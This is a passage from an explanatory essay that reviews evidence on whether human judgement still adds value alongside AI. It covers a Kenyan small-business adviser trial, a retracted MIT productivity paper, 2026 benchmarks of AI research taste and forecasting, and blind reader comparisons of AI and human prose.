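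The researchers then looked for the stage at which strong and weak owners began to differ. They trained a program to guess from an owner's messages whether the business was strong or weak, and it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance. It did no better with the AI's answers. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they acted on different suggestions. When describing recent changes to their business, 39 per cent of weak owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the figure was about 12 points higher among weak owners with it. Strong owners with the adviser described more specific changes. One car-wash owner introduced a detergent that customers wanted, and a café owner began renting out gaming accessories.

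A price cut can easily be a mistake, even when it sounds sensible. Suppose a restaurant sells 100 meals a day at 200 shillings and each meal costs 120 shillings to make, so it earns 8,000 shillings a day. If the owner cuts the price by 10 per cent, each meal earns 60 shillings instead of 80, and the restaurant has to sell 134 meals a day to earn as much as before. An owner who knows that the restaurant next door will match the cut can see that sales won't rise that much.

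In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers attribute the split to judgement, meaning the ability to tell good AI advice from bad. Their co-author David Holtz told Columbia Business School that people need "expertise as a complement to AI access". This is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly because nobody measured the owners' judgement. Owners of strong businesses may also have had more cash or better premises to carry out a good idea. The analysis of the advice was exploratory and relied on owners' own descriptions. In the paper's first version, from February 2024, Otis and colleagues suggested instead that weak owners had asked for help with harder problems.

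### The paper MIT disowned

For about six months there seemed to be much better evidence. In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported that a large American firm had introduced an AI tool for designing new materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents, with the bottom third of scientists gaining little and the best nearly doubling their output. The paper's explanation was that AI had taken over 57 per cent of idea generation and left scientists to evaluate its suggestions. According to the paper, the best scientists could tell which candidates were promising, while the others wasted resources testing bad ones.

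The paper reported almost exactly what economists who believed that judgement complements AI would have predicted, with a large sample, random assignment and a measured mechanism. Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at MIT, and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu promoted the paper. The Atlantic, the Wall Street Journal and the news section of Nature covered it, and other researchers cited it dozens of times within months.

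On 16 May 2025 MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and David Autor, both thanked in the paper, said nobody should rely on its findings. MIT had asked the preprint server hosting the paper to withdraw it, and the server later removed it, according to The Atlantic. Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing what its review found. Toner-Rodgers had left the university by then and did not respond to The Atlantic's request for comment.

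*A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted, is possibly fraudulent*, a post by a physicist who works on computational materials science, lists several warning signs that look obvious in hindsight. The sole author was a second-year student, yet the experiment had supposedly begun in 2020, years before he started his doctorate. One tool had supposedly worked for materials as different as ceramics, glasses and polymers, and nearly every measure gave a clean, statistically significant result. The physicist had read the paper earlier and taken its findings at face value. The physicist now says that a real experiment may lie behind the paper, but recommends treating it as if it contained no information.

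The paper's collapse is no evidence that good scientists gain less from AI. But it removes the only large study that claimed to observe experts gaining because they judged AI suggestions better, which leaves the Kenyan trial as the main field evidence for that idea. That trial is a real experiment, but the gain it found for top performers is less certain, and it studied small businesses whose owners had mostly never used generative AI.

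### Why the results differ

A calculation with invented numbers reproduces most of the pattern. Suppose that acting on a good suggestion from an AI adviser earns 10 and acting on a bad one loses 10. One user accepts every suggestion, while another recognises and rejects the bad ones. The table shows each user's average result per suggestion.

| Share of suggestions that are good | Accepts everything | Rejects the bad ones | Value of telling them apart |
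|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 4 | 6 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |

At 40 per cent, AI hurts the first user and helps the second, as in Kenya. At 90 per cent, both do well, with little difference between them. The customer-service assistant was probably nearer to 90 per cent, since its developer had tuned it for that one job and it made no suggestions on topics where it had too little data. A novice could benefit from accepting most of its suggestions, and an expert had little to reject.

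The table assumes that the second user can spot every bad suggestion. If neither user can, both get the result in the "accepts everything" column, and AI makes them both worse off when most of its advice is bad. Something like this seems to have happened to many of the consultants on the task outside the model's ability. Better judgement helps people only if it lets them see the AI's mistakes. A restaurant owner can see that a discount won't work on her street, but a consultant may not notice that a fluent analysis is wrong.

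How much people with better judgement gain from AI also depends on how much freedom they have to choose. Brynjolfsson's agents dealt with whatever problem the next customer brought, and the consultants worked on tasks the researchers had set. The Kenyan owners decided what to ask, which of two dozen suggestions to try and how to carry them out, so they had many more chances to choose well or badly. Agrawal and colleagues distinguish payoff judgement, knowing which action suits the situation, from opportunity judgement, noticing what could be improved. They use this distinction to explain why AI narrows gaps in some studies and widens them in others. In their terms, the Kenyan owners differed in payoff judgement. The trial gives little evidence that opportunity judgement explains the owners' different results, because strong and weak owners asked about the same things and the AI supplied the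 ideas.

In the table, being able to tell good advice from bad is worth nothing without AI advice, becomes valuable when mediocre advice arrives, and loses value as the advice improves, as in the card-payment example. The models in these studies are several generations old, so today's models would presumably give weak owners fewer bad ideas. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers also suggest giving the AI an owner's accounts and market conditions so that it can filter out generic advice itself. If that worked, the AI would be a substitute for the skill that strong owners contributed in 2023. The skill could stay valuable if people give better models harder problems, which would keep up the share of bad advice. It could also stay valuable if bad advice did more damage. If acting on a bad suggestion lost 100 instead of 10, telling good advice from bad would be worth 10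 per suggestion even when 90 per cent of suggestions were good.

### Attempts to measure judgement itself

Newer research has begun to examine evaluation skill directly but has not yet isolated it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a randomised study of training in AI use, defines an "AI Interaction Competence" that includes filtering and verifying what the AI produces. It also includes writing clear instructions and refining the work over several rounds, so a person could gain from AI through good instructions alone and still count as competent. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on generative AI and human skill, lists expertise and experience among the factors that affect how much people gain from AI and how well their trust in it matches its reliability (calibration).

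The experiments on who gains from AI are almost entirely about checking, which Margondai and colleagues distinguish from setting goals. Every owner in the Kenyan trial presumably wanted more profit, so the trial could not have shown whether people who are better at deciding what matters gain more from AI.

The most direct test compares people's skill with the AI's on the same decisions. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in the same review, pooled 106 experiments. When people working alone were more accurate than the AI, people and AI together did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. So good judgement helped when it was better than the AI's, and being better than one's colleagues was not enough. Most of the experiments used simple systems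 that sort cases into categories, and their results varied widely, so the figures may not carry over to current models. The dependence on relative skill is more likely to carry over, and if it does, fewer people will be able to add anything as AI improves.

### What employers pay for

If judgement has become more valuable, employers should be asking for it and paying more for it. *Complement or substitute?* (Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 30 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Advertisements that listed at least one AI skill more often listed analytical thinking, resilience, teamwork and two other kinds of human skill, but not significantly more often ethics or digital literacy.

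The evidence on pay is much weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it refers to "meaningful wage premiums". Among American AI roles, those asking for resilience advertised salaries about 5 per cent higher. The researchers could not confidently detect a premium for any other human skill, including analytical thinking, the skill on their list closest to judgement. The data are also correlations, and firms that hire for AI may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

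*Generative AI Adoption and Higher Order Skills* (Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) examined advertisements from 596 American public companies that were recruiting for generative AI skills. An earlier version, with 378 companies, found that jobs relying on tools such as ChatGPT had 36.7 per cent higher requirements for cognitive skills. That fits the idea that employers want people who can think about what the tools produce. But employers can easily ask for critical thinking in an advertisement, whether or not they value it, and "cognitive skills" is a far broader category than judgement.

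Employers seem to pay for skill with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that software job postings on the recruitment site Indeed rose 14 per cent in the year to April 2026, and that more than 47 per cent of them mentioned AI. It also reported that Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, saw employers willing to pay more for people trained to use AI. This premium may reward familiarity with the tools rather than judgement, and it may shrink as more people learn them. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that junior employment fell at firms adopting generative AI relative to other firms, which could mean that employers value experienced judgement or that AI does junior work.

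Margondai and colleagues report that Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations in Denmark two years after adoption. The study used payroll records covering 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces. These results are averages for whole occupations, and the effects on individual workers may differ. In Kenya, an average effect close to zero combined gains for some business owners with losses for others.

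## Can AI judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing?

If people improve on an AI's decisions mainly when their own judgement is better, the value of their judgement depends on how good the AI's is. In 2026 several research groups tried to measure how good AI judgement is. Most tested research taste, which covers choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. This matters to AI companies, which want to know how much of their own research they can automate. Research also sometimes produces a number that shows whether a choice was good, which is rarer in writing or design.

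The 2026 tests of taste used four standards for a good choice: how the chosen experiments turned out, whether experts preferred the same options, which journals accepted the work, and what other researchers went on to publish. AI's results depend heavily on the standard. The best model beat experts when judged by how the experiments turned out. When judged by which journals accepted the work, a small model with special training beat experts, while the strongest general models did little better than chance. AI still trails people when judged by expert preferences or by what other researchers later published.

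### Experiments with quick results

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested 20 AI models on eight AI research problems, each with a measurable score. They keep these problems secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one example that was not part of the test. In this example, the researcher has about 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must pick 500 million on which to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts new text, with each language counting equally. The pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages and how much junk to throw out, and testing each choice uses up computing time.

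To keep differences in programming skill from affecting the comparison, the person or model being tested only described experiments in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. It was not told whether it was working for a human or a model. Each attempt could use one high-end graphics processor for 40 hours. The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they started. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the expert standard.

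The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the time the model needed. Two attempts rarely finish on the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker one's final score and count its time as the full 40 hours. If the expert's final score is one the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model's final score is one the expert reached after 4 hours, the multiplier is 4/40, or 0.1. They compare the newest models directly with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, then use Opus 5.0's own multiplier to convert the results into multipliers relative to the experts.

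Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3. The 95 per cent interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so its lead over the experts could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, which was mostly their pay. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

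Progress looks slower in the final scores, which don't account for how much of the 40 hours a model needed. Measured as a multiple of the expert's improvement over a naive solution, they have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can hold because the last improvements usually take the longest. Suppose an expert makes 90 per cent of her improvement in the first 10 hours and the rest in the other 30. A model that matches 90 per cent of her improvement has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25, and one that matches all of it has a multiplier of 1. The second model's improvement is only about a tenth larger, but its multiplier is four times as high. So a fast-rising multiplier is good evidence that models waste fewer experiments, but weaker evidence that they find much better solutions.

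These problems also made it unusually easy to learn by trial and error, because each experiment returned a reliable practice score, typically in under ten minutes. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn ran a second version in which the models got no scores and no description of how the scoring worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the experts had kept their practice scores. Without scores, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, whereas Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding what to measure takes taste, and the newer model seems to have been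 better at it.

The strongest experts were still more careful about luck. In their first experiment they measured how much the score varied by chance, and they later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. The models beat the experts at choosing and combining known techniques for a problem somebody else had picked.

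*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) left more of the choice to the AI. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, ranked them, and forecast whether each would pass a threshold the model had set in advance. Two other AI instances then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

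The models' first choice was also the auditors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. This may not reflect taste, because picking whichever experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. Models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order. On one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument. The auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the paper. Kanke had no human comparison, and every label came from a model, so the study cannot show whether a person would have ranked the five any better.

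### Forecasting

Part of choosing an experiment is predicting its result. The economic models treat this as prediction, not judgement, but people who hire for good judgement usually pay for both. Jaffe and Sherburn asked AI models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same attempt. The best models' error is about halfway between the error from assuming that each score will equal the last and the lowest error that random variation allows.

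Forecasting contests on world events give a longer record. On Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, a team of ten professional forecasters regularly competes against the ten best AI systems. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead is easily small enough to be luck. Individual professionals have kept more of an edge, since four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer. Professionals held six of the top ten places that season, down from nine in the spring.

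Other comparisons have found similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In September, for the first time, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

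*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Telling the Future by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that people often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on past frequencies and explicit reasoning. The essay grants that AI generally has worse judgement than people, but concludes that judgement matters less in forecasting than its author used to think. If that is right, some of what people call judgement, in forecasting and elsewhere, was a substitute for analysis they didn't have time to do, and it becomes less valuable when AI can do that analysis quickly.

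AI forecasters can also practise in a way that people can't. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how developers can give a system the information available at a past date, have it forecast something that has since happened, then change its instructions, wipe its memory and have it try again. This can give feedback in minutes on questions that take months to resolve.

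### Agreement with experts

Much research offers no such feedback. For example, a proposal to detect deception in future AI systems may not prove right or wrong for years. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test for this kind of work at Anthropic, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard.

The study started from 93 real project proposals in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions could have prompted them, then wrote three new proposals for each question. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the 135 new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each set of three, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

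Before the discussions, the researchers hardly agreed. When one preferred proposal A to proposal B, the others preferred A only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement across all ratings was 49 per cent afterwards. Among only the ratings that researchers felt strongly confident about, agreement was 59 per cent before the discussions and 68 per cent after them. Only about a fifth of the comparisons met this confidence requirement, so the researchers had a shared view of a minority of cases and almost none of the rest.

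The final test has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others ranged down to 41 per cent. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and most of the others scored too close to 50 per cent to distinguish from guessing. The models date from August 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

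Some of the models' errors look easier to fix than a lack of taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question neatly, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score of 60 per cent implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

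Agreement with experts is also a doubtful standard because nobody carried out the proposals. Kanke cites two studies by Si and colleagues. In the first, expert researchers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. In the second, researchers carried out some of the ideas, and the model's advantage disappeared.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested whether models choose the same next steps as the researchers who did the work. Eight models were given the aims and results of recent machine-learning papers and chose between two next steps, one recommended in the paper itself and one taken from a similar paper. Each model saw every pair in both orders and picked the paper's own next step both times in 45 to 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected from random choice. In a small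 pilot, ten people picked it 61 per cent of the time, but they saw each pair only once, so chance for them was 50 per cent.

The models' disagreements with the authors were fairly consistent. Individual models chose the step the authors had not recommended, in both orders of presentation, in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, and at least four models did so on 24 of the 80 pairs. They often chose to scale up or generalise a method where the authors wanted to refine or apply it. This could be poor taste, but authors may also recommend a next step because it suits their laboratory's equipment or funding, and the models had no information about either.

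### The record of journals

Reviewers disagree about single papers, so Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, based their standard on journals' decisions instead. Journals have made many thousands of these decisions, and researchers broadly agree on which journals are the most selective. The team, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. They then reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its question and theoretical framing, without methods, results, authors or the journal's name. The task was to identify from the pitch which tier had published the article.

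They trained small AI models on several thousand past examples in each field, each labelled with the right answer. In management research they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers. All the test articles appeared after June 2025.

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Share placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading AI models, average | 31.1% |
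| Best of those models (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Small model trained on journal outcomes | 59.2% |

The votes exclude ties, so the editors' 41.6 per cent covers 89 of the 120 pitches. About three editors rated each pitch. More votes would probably not have closed the gap, because the junior researchers had about 21 ratings per pitch and did no better. Editors' seniority, confidence and familiarity with the topic did not predict their accuracy. Training the model took about an hour on one high-end processor.

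The general models did badly partly because they misplaced the boundaries between tiers. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 per cent of the pitches in one tier. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better, general models chose correctly 74 to 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. A larger model, GPT-4.1, improved from 76 to 84.3 per cent with training. The general models were therefore already good at picking the ideas journals prefer. Special training improved that ability modestly and added a lot of knowledge about how the field grades.

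It is harder to say whether the model learned quality or prestige. The study scores answers against journals' decisions, so an editor who judged an idea published in a leading journal to be dull was marked wrong. If Bourdieu is right that good taste mostly means sharing the preferences of the powerful, we would expect this kind of success from the model. Gong and colleagues call the journal tiers a proxy and warn that a model trained on them may inherit journals' documented bias towards incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

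They argue that the model picked up more than superficial cues, because untrained versions of the same models scored close to chance. But an untrained model may see the cues and not know which tier they go with. Their other tests are more informative. When they cut the pitches down to short statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2 per cent, down from 55, so the larger model had apparently learned something about the ideas themselves. A smaller model fell from 57.5 to 33.3 per cent, which suggests that it had relied on the wording or framing. Models trained on management and tested on other fields averaged between 32 and 38 per cent, so most of what they had learned about good questions was specific to management.

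The articles had also been through review before Gong and colleagues turned them into pitches. Referees at leading journals often make authors sharpen their framing, so the text may contain clues to the decision the model had to predict. A better test would use manuscripts as first submitted, or check whether the work the model rated highest later replicated or proved useful.

The result is still strong evidence about tacit knowledge. Although editors disagreed about individual pitches, a small model could learn a consistent standard from the record they and their colleagues had left. When Gong and colleagues instead rewarded a model for reasoning its way to the right tier, it scored only 40.3 per cent. Learning directly from examples worked better than reasoning from criteria, as one would expect if the editors' standards are hard to put into words.

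### What researchers publish next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025. They then checked how closely the proposals resembled the papers that people published in those areas between January and August 2026.

A language model summarised each paper and proposal in five parts, including the problem, the proposed approach and the research plan. The score for ideas is the share of the human papers' parts that at least one proposal matched, with extra weight on parts that few papers share. The 2026 papers score only 11 to 14 per cent against one another, because researchers mostly do different things. The AI proposals reached 18 per cent of that human level on ideas, which means they matched roughly 2 per cent of the parts. They reached 26 per cent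 of the human level on the literature they cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals helped only a little.

The agents matched the problems people chose far more often than their solutions. One 2026 paper dealt with language models that load only some of their components at a time and lose time fetching the others. Its solution was to retrain the part that selects components so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposal on the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which components it would need next. That counts as a different approach and so a failed match, though it doesn't sound like a bad idea.

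The six models tested were fairly weak. They included Llama 4 Scout from April 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 (one of Anthropic's small models) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost Google model. None was a leading company's strongest model, so the 18 per cent result is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

How often a model's proposals match human ideas may not be a good measure of its taste. Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate a sample of 192 proposals and papers without knowing which was which. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the worst ratings by a wide margin. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose proposals matched very few, scored above the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution. Matching therefore probably measures conventionality as well as quality.

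Zhong and colleagues nevertheless think that the mismatch reflects weaker ideas, and their reviewers' scores partly support this. On average, the AI proposals scored 11 points out of 100 lower than the human papers overall and 20 points lower for expected success. Proposals with no human counterpart did worst on expected success, scoring 26 points below comparable papers, while those that matched a paper scored 15 points below. But reviewers correctly identified 86 per cent of the proposals as AI-generated, so any prejudice against AI work could have affected their scores. They also mistook 39 per cent of the human papers for AI work. Published papers also have an advantage on expected success because researchers have already tried the ideas in them.

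### How far expert disagreement explains the results

AI did best where the results of a choice were known quickly, as in the research problems with practice scores, or where developers could replay past events, as in forecasting. It also did well where it could learn from thousands of past decisions. It may have done worse elsewhere because models lack a skill that experts have, or because the experts' own choices are too inconsistent for any judge to match.

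A calculation with the agreement figures from Baig and colleagues suggests that both are partly true. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with the same probability. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 62 per cent of the time, they agree on 0.62² + 0.38², or about 53 per cent, of pairs, matching the figure for the first round of ratings. Even a flawless judge would then match an expert only 62 per cent of the time, so a low score against such ratings would be very weak evidence that a model has poor judgement.

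On the 92 selected pairs, agreement of 77 per cent implies that experts were right about 87 per cent of the time, while Fable 5's score of 60 per cent implies that it was right about 64 per cent of the time. That is a real advantage for the experts, but only on cases that a confident expert had found clear. On the large majority of comparisons, the same experts were barely better than chance, and nobody has compared them with AI on those cases. The calculation also overstates the experts' accuracy if they share the same fashions, because they would then agree more often without being right more often.

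This weakens the case for paying people for their research taste when results are slow. Some people may have very good taste, but an employer could not easily find them, since neither seniority nor confidence identified the accurate editors in Gong and colleagues' study. With fast feedback, employers could identify them, but the same feedback could be used to train AI systems to compete with them.

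People and models make different mistakes, so both can be useful. On the 89 management pitches with a clear vote, the editors' majority, a pair of trained models, or both were right in 77.5 per cent of cases. Reaching that figure in practice would require knowing which to believe in each case. The trained models' confidence gives some help with this. Across the eight fields, they were right on 94.6 per cent of the pitches in their most confident tenth, whereas the editors were no more confident when right than when wrong. Gong and colleagues propose that journals use such models to sort the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people, which would give editors fewer pitches to judge.

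A review of four AI companies by the evaluation group METR, which Kanke cites, found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or decide budgets by early 2026. However, cheap AI labour can reduce the need to choose between experiments, even if AI's taste doesn't improve. In Kanke's study, a model working alone cost about $15 for each set of five experiments, including writing the code and running it. At that price, a laboratory can run all five and doesn't need anyone with the taste to pick the best. It still needs that person when the choice is between two drug trials, or between training runs that would occupy a data centre for months. Mistakes there cost far more and take much longer to show. By contrast, the problems on which Opus 5.5 beat the experts ran on a single processor and returned a score within minutes.

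## Can AI learn taste in writing, art and design?

AI already writes short prose that pleases general readers, and with special training it can please most expert readers too. It is much less reliable at judging other people's work. Novels and logos don't come with scores, so whether either ability counts as taste depends on what makes one judgement of them better than another.

### Whose verdict counts

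David Hume's essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) discusses the popular view that beauty exists only in the mind of the person looking, so nobody's taste can be wrong. Hume thought people abandon this view when two writers differ greatly in quality, because anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby as equal to Milton would look ridiculous. His standard was the joint verdict of good critics, people with sound sense and fine perception who have practised judging art, compared many works and put aside their prejudices.

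Hume illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's relatives taste wine from a barrel. One detects leather and the other iron, and everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Critics of novels can rarely settle a dispute with evidence like the key, so Hume had to rely on agreement among critics.

The two views imply different tests of AI. On Hume's view, practised judges should compare AI's work with people's without knowing which is which, and their preferences mean little unless they agree. On the popular view, training gives nobody extra authority, and AI passes if it gives each person something they like, so a model that always pleases the same 60 per cent of readers still fails the other 40 per cent. Anthropic has described its aim in terms close to Hume's. When it called Claude Opus 4.7 "more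 tasteful", a spokesperson told Axios, for *AI's taste test*, that the model's work was closer to what an experienced practitioner would consider great.

### Blind comparisons of prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran both tests on the same texts. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. For each passage, the writer received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

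Readers then saw a human and an AI passage with the same content, without knowing who had written either. They picked the one they thought was better written, or closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage.

| Model and question | Trained writers | General readers |
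|---|---|---|
| Instructions only: better written | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions only: closer to the author | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned: better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned: closer to the author | 74% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than these percentages. For example, the general readers' odds ratio of 5.42 for the quality of the fine-tuned passages corresponds to choosing them 70 per cent of the time. The figures for the models that had only instructions are converted the same way.

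The trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, as Hume would expect of practised judges. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the writers reached 0.41 when judging the quality of the first set of passages and 0.67 for those from the fine-tuned models. General readers reached 0.08 and 0.12. The writers' agreement makes their change of mind harder to dismiss. Once the models had been fine-tuned, they agreed more closely about which passages were better, and more often than not they preferred the AI's.

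Much of the improvement seems to have come from removing clichés and other machine-like features. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the passages written from instructions alone and only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to reject the passages that the detector rated most machine-like, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, examined the reasons readers gave. General readers mostly praised flow and clarity, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Of the 21 writers interviewed after learning what they had chosen, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

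The experiment is strong evidence that a model can copy the results of a writer's taste from that writer's books, much as a small model learned journal editors' standards from their decisions. It is weaker evidence that AI doesn't need such a writer. The researchers decided what would happen in each passage, so the models never had to choose what was worth writing about. The human competitors were imitating someone else's voice, and the fine-tuned models produced only 30 passages in total.

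Experts and the public had already disagreed about writing by older models. In *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024), non-experts rated AI stories as more creative than human ones. Their ratings correlated with features such as length, while experts focused more on meaning. In a 2024 study of poetry by Porter and Machery, readers identified the AI's poems only 46.6 per cent of the time and rated them higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

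In a New York Times quiz in early 2026, more than 86,000 readers chose between passages by famous authors and versions by Claude Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *Problems with AI prose* lists the results for the five pairs. The AI beat a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan by 65 to 35, tied with Cormac McCarthy, and lost narrowly to Ursula Le Guin, Hilary Mantel and Elizabeth Bishop, so its overall lead came from one pair. Claude had also seen each human passage before writing its own version.

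The post's author preferred the human version every time, mainly because its comparisons made sense when examined. Le Guin's wizard warns that "to light a candle is to cast a shadow", which is literally true. Claude's healers warn that "a fever brought down will rise again somewhere", but nothing in the passage supports this. Hume's practised critics should notice this kind of difference, though a hurried reader might not.

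### Longer works and book sales

As FlowingData (2026) pointed out, short passages like those in the quiz don't have to stay coherent for long. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), researchers gave keen readers a human and an AI translation of the same 8,000-word excerpt from a published book. Those who read closely preferred the human version in 522 of 772 choices, or 68 per cent. In more immersive reading, readers preferred it in 19 of 30 choices, which could easily be luck. Readers struggled to identify the AI version reliably, so many probably responded to the translator's choices without knowing a person had made them.

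Sales are another test, closer to the popular view, because buyers pay for what they expect to like. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels, such as romances and thrillers, sold on Amazon. None of the books disclosed whether AI had written any of the text. Books in which more than a quarter of the text appeared to be AI-written made up 20 per cent of titles but only 12.1 per cent of sales around their launch. Books with no detected AI text made up 62.9 per cent of titles and 71.7 per cent of sales, so they sold nearly twice as many copies per title as the books with the most AI text.

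Prose may not explain the whole gap, because sales also depend on covers, advertising and price. The gap has also been closing, and by the second quarter of 2026 books with substantial AI text made up about 20 per cent of sales in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023. Among the bestsellers, these books contained more phrases found in only a few earlier books, and the highest earners contained the most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that their appeal may come partly from the taste of earlier authors.

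### AI as a judge of creative work

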